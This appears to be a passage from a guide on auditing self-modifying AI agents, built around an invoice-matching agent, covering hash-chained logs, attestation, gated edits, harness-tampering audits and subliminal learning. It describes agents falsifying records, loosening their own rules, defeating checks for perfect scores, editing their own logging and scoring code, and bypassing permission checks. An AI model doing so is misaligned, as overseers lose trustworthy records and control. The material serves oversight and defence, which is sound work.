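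The main working precedent for such logs is a system for website certificates. A browser uses a certificate to check that it has reached the real site, so a company that issues one to the wrong person may let an impostor pose as the site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs that anyone can audit and check for suspect certificates. Nordberg (2014) noted in *Auditable logs?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, that the system was already using Merkle trees of the kind Crosby and Wallach proposed.

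When a log accepts a certificate, it issues a signed timestamp. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later request an inclusion proof, and if the log can't supply one, the failure is evidence that the log misbehaved. To discourage companies from leaving certificates out, Laurie and colleagues intended for browsers to eventually refuse any certificate that wasn't in a log.

The wholesaler could borrow this idea by having the ledger reject any request to close an invoice unless it came with a signed receipt from the log. The agent then couldn't close an invoice without logging it first. The company that hosts the ledger would have to agree to check the receipts. Outside scrutiny is harder to copy. Certificates are public and website owners have good reason to look for false ones, whereas the invoice log is confidential and few outsiders would take the trouble to read it.

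### Unedited, complete and true

A seller who calls a log "verifiable" may mean that nobody edited an entry, that no entry is missing, or that the entries are true, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

An auditor can check whether anyone edited an entry by comparing the log with a hash that a witness stored after the recorder wrote the entry. The same comparison shows whether anyone deleted an entry that the hash covered.

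Showing that nothing is missing is harder, because no witness can detect an event that was never logged. The auditor has to rely on the morning comparison of the log with the ledger, or on a ledger that rejects unlogged requests.

Cryptography cannot show whether a log entry is true, because a hash function processes only the entry's text and cannot check it against events. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious program can insert garbage into their log, and agents did falsify records in July 2026. A signature can still show whose key signed a false entry, and a witness can show that the entry was written no later than a certain time. If the agent had falsely blamed transfer fees for the loosened rule, the finance manager would need other evidence, such as bank statements, to discover that no bank had deducted fees.

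### Halo-record and the Internet-Drafts

Developers have begun to package these techniques for AI agents. Halo-record, a free Python package by Brian Kuan described in the Help Net Security article, records an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in a hash chain. It stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of raw values. At about 5,300 lines of code, it is short enough for a determined reviewer to read in full.

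*halo-record* normally sits inside the agent, so an agent with access to its own harness could change or remove it. An operator can reduce this risk by feeding it from a gateway's logs, which the package supports. The Python package index describes *halo-record* as an "audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit". But a vendor that holds the only copy of the chain can edit it and recalculate the hashes, so the description is accurate only if there is an independent witness. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a witness service. He told Help Net Security that most adopters so far were engineers and security researchers trying it out.

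Other developers have proposed common formats through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Their documents are individual Internet-Drafts, which are not standards. An Internet-Draft is valid for at most six months, and the IETF tells readers to cite it only as work in progress.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a hash-chained record that includes the agent's version, partly to meet the logging requirement in the EU AI Act. Its most useful addition is a field showing whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. An entry written beforehand can be evidence that the action was authorised, while one written afterwards shows only what happened. For high-risk systems, the draft requires entries both before and after an agent changes anything outside itself. It lets an agent with a weak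 or unverified identity keep its own records but recommends an independent recorder for others, because an agent that records itself could leave things out.

Sharif's method of deleting personal data weakens the chain. The operator replaces the record with a "tombstone" that contains the old record's hash, and the checking software accepts the break. Since the later hashes stay the same, a witness's stored hash would still match. The accountants could see that a record had been deleted, but they would have to trust the operator that it contained personal data and not the change to the tolerance. Crosby and Wallach's labels allow a stricter method, in which the owner can delete old entries and prove that none of them was flagged.

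Another draft on the IETF's website, *The Agent Record* (2026), relies more on outside parties. A registry keeps a log for each agent and, in its current deployment, signs a new Merkle root every five minutes. Independent witnesses check each root against the last one they saw. The agent also logs a hash of its memory file when it stores the file, then hashes the file again at the start of its next session and compares the two hashes. They would differ if someone had added "this customer always rounds down; accept" to the invoice agent's notes between sessions, but they would match if the agent had written the note itself before storing the file.

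*The Agent Record* requires checking software to give one of four verdicts. "Witnessed" requires valid proofs and the signature of a witness that had seen an earlier root and confirmed that the log had only grown since. "Consistent-unwitnessed" means that the proofs are valid but there is no such witness. "Unanchored" means that every key used in the check came from the file under examination, so a forger could have made the whole file. Any failed proof or conflict with a witness gives "diverged".

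The need for the "unanchored" verdict became clear when two outside reviewers each found a case in which the project's checking software trusted a key from the file it was checking. The developers then found that the software would also accept forged proofs for logs of more than about 4.3 billion entries, because some programming languages cut large numbers down to 32 bits during a certain operation. They have fixed these faults, but nobody else had built a checker from the draft's text when they published it in August 2026. Anderson's demand for a mechanism small enough to verify evidently applies to software that checks logs as well as software that writes them.

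### What hardware attestation adds

A witness can confirm that a log has only grown, but the hashes don't identify the program that wrote it. If the agent replaced the recorder with one that skipped every change to the tolerance, the new recorder could continue the chain without a break. Hardware attestation can expose the replacement. A protected part of the computer's hardware calculates a hash of the recorder as it loads and signs that hash with a key that ordinary software can't read. The accountants compare the signed hash with that of the recorder they examined. Some hardware can also run the recorder in a protected area, so that even an agent with administrator rights can't read the recorder's memory or take its signing key.

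The accountants then have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer. Crosby and Wallach note that such systems must withstand an attacker with complete physical access, which the wholesaler has if the machine is in its office. They prefer to make the log's owner prove its good behaviour, though they would accept trusted hardware as one of the auditors. Attestation also usually describes a program as it loads, so it may not reveal that someone later exploited a bug in the recorder.

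Attestation suits the recorder better than the agent. The accountants can approve one version of the recorder and expect the same hash every night, whereas the agent's hash changes whenever it rewrites its script. The wholesaler could keep the recorder fixed and have it hash the agent's files before each run. The finance manager could then tell from an unexpected hash that the script had changed, but not what the change was or whether to accept it.

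## Tracking an agent's changes to its own code and instructions

To see what changed in the invoice agent's script, the finance manager needs the old and new versions side by side. To stop a bad change from lasting, the wholesaler also needs a gate, a check that every self-modification must pass before it takes permanent effect. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) expresses a gated update as a formula. In simplified notation,

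*zₜ₊₁ = Apply(zₜ, u)* if *Gate(u) = 1*, and *zₜ₊₁ = zₜ* otherwise,

where *zₜ* is the agent's current state and *u* is the proposed update. An update that fails the check leaves the agent as it was. The gate can consist of automatic tests, a person's approval, company policy or a mixture of these. With a lenient gate, the agent adapts quickly but accumulates stale notes and conflicting rules. With a strict one, it loses some changes that would have helped.

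### One edit from proposal to rollback

Suppose the wholesaler no longer lets the agent edit its own script, only propose changes. On October 4 the agent proposes accepting payments up to 2 percent short because foreign banks deduct transfer fees. It should attach the payments that prompted the proposal so the finance manager can check the bank statements for those fees.

The manager then reads a diff, a list of the lines that the edit removes and adds:

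```
- if payment == invoice_amount:
+ if payment >= 0.98 * invoice_amount:
      mark_as_paid(invoice)
```

Ordinary software computes the diff from the two files, so the diff doesn't depend on the agent's description of the change, which is incomplete here. The new line accepts €985 for an invoice of €1,000, as the agent proposed. It also accepts €10,000 because it sets no upper limit, so an overpayment that used to go to the clerk would now pass unnoticed.

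The manager should compare the proposal with the last version a person approved. If the agent raised the tolerance by half a percentage point on each of four nights, every nightly diff would look trivial, but the total increase would be two percentage points.

The next step is to run the new version in a sandbox, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. A sandbox is an isolated environment with no access to live data, outside services or the agent's persistent state. The wholesaler could copy last month's payments into the sandbox, run both versions of the script on them, and list the invoices where their results differ. (Nakajima's ActiveGraph can produce a similar list by comparing two copies of a run.) The clerk has already dealt with these payments, so the manager can count how often the new rule would have been wrong. But if nobody overpaid last month, the test can't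 reveal the missing upper limit.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a scheme in which a new skill that passes its tests waits in a staging library until a human reviewer approves it. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Google's Gemini CLI applies an automatically extracted memory or skill only if the user approves it, while Anthropic's Claude Code writes its project memory directly and lets the user inspect and edit it. An operator could reasonably choose between these approaches according to the stakes. A note that one customer pays on Fridays needs less scrutiny than a new matching script, which may need integration tests, trial tasks that the agent has never seen and a way to reverse the change.

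The manager's approval should contain the hash of version 42, so that it applies to an exact text. If the manager approves only "the tolerance change", the agent could alter the script again before the harness installs it. The approval should also say what version 42 may do, because a permission for version 41 doesn't obviously extend to it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) deals with a harder form of this problem, in which several generations of an agent are live at once. If version 41 is still finishing a batch when version 42 starts, the wholesaler has to decide whether both may close invoices.

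The harness then commits the new version, saving it with a time, an author and a link to the previous version, its parent. In git, each commit's identifier is a hash that covers the files and the parent's identifier, so the history is a hash chain like the log's. The wholesaler should keep this history on a server where the agent can propose changes but can't alter earlier commits. The same sequence can govern changes to a physical machine. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* describes RegenHarness, which requires changes to a robot's configuration to pass fixed tests and receive authorisation before release. Its developers tried it on a real four-legged robot.

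If version 42 of the script turns out badly, the harness can quickly reinstall version 41, but this doesn't reopen the invoices that version 42 closed. The manager can find those invoices by looking up the script version in the event records. Reinstalling the old script may not restore the old behaviour. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* points out that a rollback must also restore the indexes, software dependencies and settings that went with the change.

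The agent may also have learned from the bad version. *Layered Mutability* (2026) calls this a ratchet, because reverting a file doesn't undo the memories the agent formed while using it. After a month under version 42, the invoice agent might have written "this customer always rounds down; accept" in its notes, and that note would survive the return to version 41. The deepest layer that is still changing should therefore determine how often someone reviews the agent. If the agent retrained its model every weekend, the manager would have to check the script before each retraining, while a rollback could still undo the whole change.

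Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, trace how a bad edit can spread. A coding agent finds a way around a permission check, saves it as a reusable skill and earns a high score with it. A model that later trains on the agent's work may pick up the same shortcut, and deleting the skill won't remove the shortcut from that model. They therefore want reviewers to examine whole lineages as well as single updates. They add that the same fault in several descendants doesn't prove inheritance, because the fault may have some other common cause. To tell whether it was inherited, a reviewer needs records of where each component came from and separate tests of each descendant.

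### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code. The system proposes, makes and tests changes automatically, using a benchmark instead of human approval. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The researchers considered such proofs impossible in practice, so their system tests each new version instead.

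It begins with an archive containing one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats this cycle:

1. The algorithm draws a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. A separate model reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one improvement, written as a request to a software engineer.
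3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the algorithm gives the strongest agents another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.

The parent's chance of selection follows a formula. An agent that solves a share *α* of its tasks and has *n* working children receives the weight

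*w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)*,

and its chance is this weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. One that solves 20 percent has a weight of 0.047, so the algorithm picks it about a tenth as often. Once the stronger agent has four working children, its weight falls to 0.1, only about twice that of the weaker one.

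After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in existing Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released in 2024, so the result doesn't show what current agents can do. The model's weights never changed, so the gain came from changes to the harness, the code around the model. For example, one change let the agent replace a passage of text instead of overwriting a whole file, and another had it make several attempts at a task and use another model to choose the best. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

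A child doesn't have to outperform its parent to stay in the archive. The best agent's own lineage includes two versions, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. An operator who saved only the improvements would have lost both. The archive also kept the search going when an edit went wrong, and only 51.3% of the children could still edit code. When the researchers kept only the latest working version, the best score was 23.0%.

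The agents couldn't modify the code that maintained the archive and selected parents. An agent could produce a bad child, but it couldn't remove an ancestor from the archive or change the formula for selecting parents. It could still influence the score used in that formula.

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox with a time limit, monitored the code changes and used the archive to trace each agent's lineage. They report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, but they warn that selecting for benchmark scores could amplify faults that the benchmark doesn't measure, and that repeated edits could make the code too complex for people to understand. In an appendix experiment with a different goal, one variant earned a perfect score by defeating the check on its behaviour instead of correcting the behaviour. A reviewer can find such an edit in the lineage, but only by reading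 the code changes. The paper also raises the option of giving future systems a part that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

### HyperAgents

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure, written by the researchers, to choose which improvement to try next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too. Its system, HyperAgents, combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites the code of both. The meta agent can therefore change how it looks for improvements. During the experiments, it developed a lasting memory and ways of tracking performance that the first version lacked.

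These changes also helped on other tasks. Meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot reward design also produced better agents for grading mathematics. When Zhang and colleagues transferred the task agent and the meta agent separately, nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. An edit to the meta agent therefore deserves closer review than an edit to a single tool, because it can affect every later edit.

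Suppose the invoice agent also rewrites the nightly routine that reviews its mistakes and generates proposals, and the new version ignores customers' complaints. The matching script hasn't changed, so its diff is empty. But the agent will base its later proposals on incomplete evidence, and the manager may not notice because each proposal looks reasonable by itself. The version history should therefore cover this routine, and each proposal should be labeled with the version that produced it.

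In the main HyperAgents experiments, the model's weights, the evaluation procedure and the method of selecting parents stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues also report preliminary tests in which agents improved the selection method, and say that a fully self-referential system could in principle change its evaluation too. An operator of such a system would need to keep an old evaluator and run it on every generation, because otherwise a rising score might mean only that the test had become easier.

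### A gate outside the agent's reach

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let an agent change only its written rules. Their software surrounds an existing agent, scores its work after each turn and posts a notice when progress stalls or gets worse. The agent can then read the notice, inspect the trace and write a new rule for itself, and a gate determines whether the rule is accepted. The agent can't edit the gate, the evaluator that produces the scores, the past sessions used for testing, or the record of why the gate accepted each rule.

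The gate tests a rule by replaying up to three past sessions that contain the failure and up to two protected sessions, in which some aspect of the work went well. Let *Δⱼ(sᵢ)* be the change in score *j* on session *sᵢ* when the rule is in force, with scores running from 0 to 1. The gate accepts the rule if

The target score *t* rises by at least 0.05 on at least one failed session (*Δₜ(sᵢ) ≥ 0.05*), and no score falls by 0.05 or more on any replayed session (*Δⱼ(sᵢ) > −0.05*).

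If the invoice agent wrote a rule to accept payments up to 2 percent short, a failed session might be one where it had left legitimate foreign payments unmatched, and a protected session might be one where it had correctly sent a short domestic payment to the clerk. The gate would reject the rule if it raised the target score on the failed session from 0.60 to 0.80 but lowered a score on the protected session from 1.00 to 0.90.

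When replay is impossible, the gate monitors the next three sessions and accepts the rule if the failure stops or becomes less common. This test uses no protected sessions, so it can't detect damage elsewhere. It was also much more lenient than replay, rejecting no rules on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay wasn't available. The rule also has to be in force during the trial, so an untested rule about payments could cause the agent to close real invoices.

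Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on tasks from three benchmarks, with and without the system. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate accepted 1,244. It rejected 383 because of replay results, and 211 of those (55%) had helped with the failure that prompted them but made something else worse. An operator who checked only whether a rule helped with that failure would have kept all 211. The number of harmful rules may be higher, because two protected sessions can't represent everything an agent does well.

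The evidence that the gate improves performance is weaker. Average task scores were higher with the system in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear, the larger being a rise from 0.669 to 0.701. The researchers didn't test a version that accepted every rule immediately, so the gains could come from the rules rather than the gate. The extra checks multiplied spending by 1.72 and run time by roughly 1.7 to 7.

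Rules that passed individually could still do harm together. In one set of runs, the average number of active rules rose from 13 in the first quarter to 70 in the last, while the system went from an advantage of 0.017 to a deficit of 0.016. The rules may have contradicted each other or crowded the model's context. A second check, which replays stored sessions with all the active rules, didn't prevent the decline. It covers only sessions with a recorded failure and looks for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single session, whereas this decline was small and spread over many tasks. The wholesaler therefore has reason to occasionally rerun last month's payments with the complete set of rules, even if every rule passed its own test.

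Tayebati and colleagues also assume that the agent isn't trying to defeat the system. They don't defend against an agent that stores its changes somewhere else or manipulates the evaluator.

### Edits that tamper with the harness

An agent that can edit its own scoring code can raise its score without getting better. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) calls this harness tampering, and also applies the term to edits that break rules such as those on authorisation or the completeness of records. Its opening example is a mostly harmless change in which two lines replace the measured accuracy with a fixed value of 1.0 before the program saves it.

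Each case has two labels. The first identifies the function of the harness in which the case occurs. Execution runs a version of the agent, and evaluation scores its output. Selection decides which versions to keep. Recording writes down versions, results and decisions, and propagation supplies material to later iterations. The second label identifies which of seven obligations the edit violates. The examples from the invoice agent are invented.

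| Obligation | What must hold | A violation by the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | Counts every closed invoice as a correct match |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what it represents | Saves the accuracy as 100 percent whatever the test found |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows its required procedure | Skips the comparison with the old script |
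| Authorisation and access boundaries | Actions and resources stay within permitted limits | Reads the clerk's answers before the test |
| Protected artefact and state integrity | A protected object keeps its required contents | Edits the file of test payments |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item carries the correct version, run and source | Credits version 41's result to version 42 |
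| Required-set completeness | Nothing required is missing when someone needs it | Leaves failed payments out of the report |

The fixed accuracy of 1.0 violates representational fidelity in the recording function. An auditor can assign both labels by comparing the code before and after the edit, without judging the agent's intention, so "tampering" in this sense can include an honest mistake.

Real edits don't come with verified labels, so Wang and colleagues created test cases. They took recorded changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, HyperAgents and AFlow, a system that searches for better agent workflows, and had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, insert one to five pairs of edits into each change. One edit in each pair violated an obligation, and the other served the same apparent purpose at the same place without violating it, so an auditor couldn't succeed merely by recognising the style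 of the inserted code.

In the classification task (1,765 samples), the auditor judged a specified piece of code. In the localisation task (1,801 samples), it had to find the tampered lines in the whole change. Localisation is closer to an operator's situation, since nobody marks the suspicious lines in advance. In the results table, recall is the share of tampered edits that the auditor found, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inserted edits that it flagged.

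| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Localisation recall | Localisation false-positive rate | Cost of localisation run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93.00 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $68.60 |
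| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | $3.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

The best classification accuracy was 90.4%, but models given only instructions located between 24.8% and 86.7% of the tampered edits. The small Qwen model, after training on similar examples, located a high share of them, largely because it flagged almost everything. Even strong auditors often misidentified the fault. GPT 5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the tampered edits but named the right obligation for only 61.3% and the right function for 49.2%. The finance manager might therefore receive a correct warning with the wrong explanation. One model invented all the tampering in the test, and a real agent might tamper in other ways.

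Because Luna was cheap for its accuracy, Wang and colleagues then used it to audit published runs of five systems. Three of these had supplied the test cases. The other two were ADAS, which designs new agents, and ScientistOne, which automates research but doesn't evolve its own harness.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings carried by the final best agents |
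|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | No lineage available |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

These figures rest on one model's judgements. The researchers checked a sample of Luna's predictions by hand but didn't confirm every finding. False alarms could account for a considerable part of the rates, because an iteration counts if Luna flags even one of its edits. For example, if Luna wrongly flagged each harmless edit with a probability of 6.3%, independently of the others, it would flag at least one edit in about 48% of iterations with ten harmless edits. Luna also misses some tampering, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

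The last column shows whether later agents inherited suspect edits that nobody removed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents, some suspect edits from the first ten iterations remained in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. The published material for ADAS didn't contain enough information to match parent agents with their children, so an auditor could see how often Luna flagged edits but not whether later agents inherited them.

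The type of finding varied between systems. In HyperAgents, 59% concerned evaluation, and in ADAS, 42% concerned execution. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, about 50 of 166 findings (30%) concerned recording, including changes to logging and state tracking. The fixed archive could preserve every version of an agent, but the agent could edit the code that logged its own tool calls. A reviewer might therefore have a complete lineage but be unable to rely on the logs of what each version did.

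### When most edits are harmless

How much an operator should trust a warning depends on the auditor's recall, its false-positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of edits that are bad. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 edits, of which 20 are bad, and the operator uses Luna to review them. With a recall of 74.9% and a false-positive rate of 6.3%, Luna catches about 15 of the bad edits and also flags about 62 of the 980 good ones. The operator receives about 77 warnings, and only about one in five is correct.

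In general, if *p* is the share of bad edits, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of correct warnings is

*rp / (rp + f(1 − p))*.

If half the edits were bad, 92 percent of Luna's warnings would be correct. If only 20 in 1,000 were bad, about 19 percent of the same auditor's warnings would be correct. The false-positive rate might be lower in ordinary use, because the harmless edits in the test resembled tampering, but an operator would have to measure the rate on its own agent.

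Other models would make a different mix of errors. GPT 5.6 Sol would catch about 17 of the 20 bad edits but raise about 91 false alarms. Gemini 3.7 Flash would raise only about two false alarms but miss 15 of the bad edits. With Luna, a person would need to read 77 diffs carefully instead of 1,000, but about five bad edits would go unexamined. The operator shouldn't let Luna reject edits automatically, because four out of five rejections would be mistakes.

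The wholesaler can make the auditor's job easier by moving the scoring and logging code where the agent can't edit it. The server can then reject any proposal that would change those files, without needing a model to judge whether the edit is tampering. Luna and the finance manager would still have to review changes to the matching script, including the one with no upper limit.

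## Tracking changes to a model's weights

The finance manager could question the 2 percent tolerance because the agent had proposed it as a line of code. The agent's model could instead judge each payment without the script, and the agent could retrain it every weekend on the clerk's corrections. By the third weekend the model might accept €985 for an invoice of €1,000, but nobody would find a tolerance such as 0.98 written in its weights.

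People can read a line of code because the programming language gives each symbol a fixed meaning, but a single weight has no fixed meaning. A tolerance, for example, would come from the combined effect of many weights, and the same weights might also help the model read dates or write emails. A program can easily subtract the old weights from the new ones, but *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) describes such differences as "not generally interpretable".

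### Identifying and storing a checkpoint

The wholesaler can at least tell which model made a decision. After each weekend's training, the harness can hash the new checkpoint and store that hash beside the parent checkpoint's hash. If every event record includes the current hash, the manager can find all the invoices that a bad model closed and confirm that Monday's model is the one that passed Sunday's tests.

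The hash doesn't indicate how the model behaves. It changes completely after a trivial change to one weight, just as it does after a weekend of training that doubles the tolerance. Saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash, although the model behaves the same. An operator that rents its model usually has no file to hash and must trust the provider not to change the weights behind a version name.

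The record of a change can be much smaller than the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common training method, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For one matrix of weights *W*, the new matrix is

*W′ = W + BA*,

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. (The full formula, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out, also multiplies *BA* by a constant that controls the size of the update.) The width of *B* is the adapter's rank. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* and *A* contain 65,536 numbers each, so the operator can store the whole change as 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent of the original.

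Storing an adapter therefore takes little space, and the operator can restore the old weights exactly by running the model without it. But 131,072 numbers, like 16.8 million, are too many for a person to read, and a model contains many such matrices. Comparing two adapters can also mislead. If someone doubled every number in *B* and halved every number in *A*, the product *BA* would stay the same and so would the model's behaviour, but a list of differences would show changes throughout the adapter.

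### SEAL, a model that writes its own training data

Retraining on the clerk's corrections still depends on a person's judgement. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write its own training material. In their main experiment with this system, SEAL, they wanted a model to absorb the facts in a passage so that it could later answer questions without seeing the passage. One round works as follows:

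1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. It writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages.
2. The software uses LoRA to train a temporary version of the model on each self-edit.
3. The temporary version answers questions about the passage from memory. The software repeats the training and the test with three random seeds and averages the scores.
4. For each passage, the software keeps the self-edit with the best score.
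5. The software trains the model on the 50 winning self-edits, so that it writes better ones in the next round.

A round of SEAL takes 750 trial updates and about six hours on two high-end processors. The original model answered 32.7% of the test questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, and adding the model's self-edits raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of SEAL, the model's self-edits raised it to 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% from material that the much larger GPT-4.1 wrote.

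In SEAL, the weight updates in step 2 teach the model facts, while the update in step 5 changes how it writes its training data from then on. An operator should review the step 5 update more closely because it affects later updates, just as an edit to the meta agent in HyperAgents deserves more attention than an edit to a tool.

According to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that changes the harness. SEAL and this later study allow only training data and training settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. This makes logging easier, because everything the model contributes passes through one point as text. An operator could record the following:

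| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Hash of the parent checkpoint | Identifies the model that the update started from |
| Passage and all five self-edits | Shows what the model tried to teach itself, including rejected attempts |
| Training settings and random seed | Lets someone repeat the run |
| New adapter or checkpoint, with its hash | Preserves the exact result |
| Test questions, answers and scores | Explains why the software chose one self-edit over the others |
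| Scores on earlier tasks | Reveals what the model has forgotten |

The settings matter because the model may choose them. In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, a smaller model chose its own learning rate and the number of times to repeat the training data. The operator should keep the checkpoint as well as the recipe for making it. Parallel processors can round numbers in a different order each time, so a repeated run may produce slightly different weights and a different hash.

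Operators can easily neglect scores on earlier tasks. When Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. The invoice agent might similarly learn one customer's habits and get worse at handling another's. Zweiger and colleagues also suggest that future models could write their own test questions, so that SEAL could learn from text that comes without them. An operator of such a system would need a test that the model didn't write.

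### Training data that looks harmless

Even with all these records, an operator could read every line of the training data and still miss what the model learned. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, trained another copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher instructed to love wolves, it did so in up to 50.4% of answers under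 the model's default instructions, and in up to 97.9% when the instructions in both training and testing called the model ChatGPT.

The effect depended heavily on the adapter's rank and the student's standing instructions. An adapter of rank 32 gave the 50.4% figure, and one of rank 8 gave only 20.8%. When Nief and colleagues removed the standing instructions that the rank-32 student had seen during training, the figure fell to 12.9%. The operator should therefore test a new checkpoint under the instructions it will have in deployment, because a test under other instructions may miss the trait.

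Training data may contain no suspicious line for an auditor to find. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher model's numbers with random ones that matched only in frequency. This data still produced 40–92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In that case, training the student to imitate the teacher's output on any subject tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, which can transfer the trait. They found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, which suggested that a shared starting point might be necessary.

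Tang and colleagues have since found transfer without one, though it was usually much weaker. They compared each student with control students whose training numbers came from a teacher without the preference. The table gives the share of students that favoured the animal more than any control did, and the typical size of the effect in those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
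|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

An agent that trains on its own output matches the first and fourth rows, where the effect was strongest. But Tang and colleagues found no consistent difference between same-model pairs and others when students learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next word instead of from finished numbers.

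Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on LoRA. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of that method because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues observed it in a small Pythia model after training all the weights, so an operator can't count on full training to prevent it. Both teams mostly studied harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal, and none of these experiments tested whether a looser payment rule would spread through unrelated data.

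As a simple precaution, the wholesaler should still record which checkpoint wrote each model-written training example and what instructions it had at the time. In the wolf experiment, the teacher's preference came entirely from its instructions, and the filtered numbers contained no sign of them. If an agent told to keep the clerk's queue short wrote practice invoices for its successor, the manager would want to know about that instruction even if every invoice looked ordinary.

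### Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers can also look for the effects of training inside the model. As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Model diffing compares the activations of the old and new models on the same text.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a simple form of this method. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and calculated

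*dⱼ* = average of (*aⱼ(new) − aⱼ(old)*),

where *aⱼ* is the activation in the middle of the model at the *j*th token, a token being a word or part of one. They needed only the first five tokens of each sample. To interpret the result, they found the words that the model associated with *dⱼ*. They also added a multiple of *dⱼ* to the new model's activations while it wrote, which exaggerated whatever the training had changed. One of their test models had acquired a love of cats from number sequences. With the difference added, it answered a request for a joke about a barista with "a cozy cat coffee".

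Minder and colleagues gave this information to an AI agent and let it ask each model five questions. The agent identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of 33 test models, including the cat-loving one. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no information about activations did so for 39%. This is encouraging for operators of self-training agents, because the comparison revealed a preference that nobody could have found by reading the training data.

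The method worked because most of the test models had trained on a single narrow subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. An agent that chose varied training material could therefore hide a change without intending to. The clerk's corrections probably cover a narrow subject, but any general text the wholesaler mixed in to prevent forgetting might weaken the traces.

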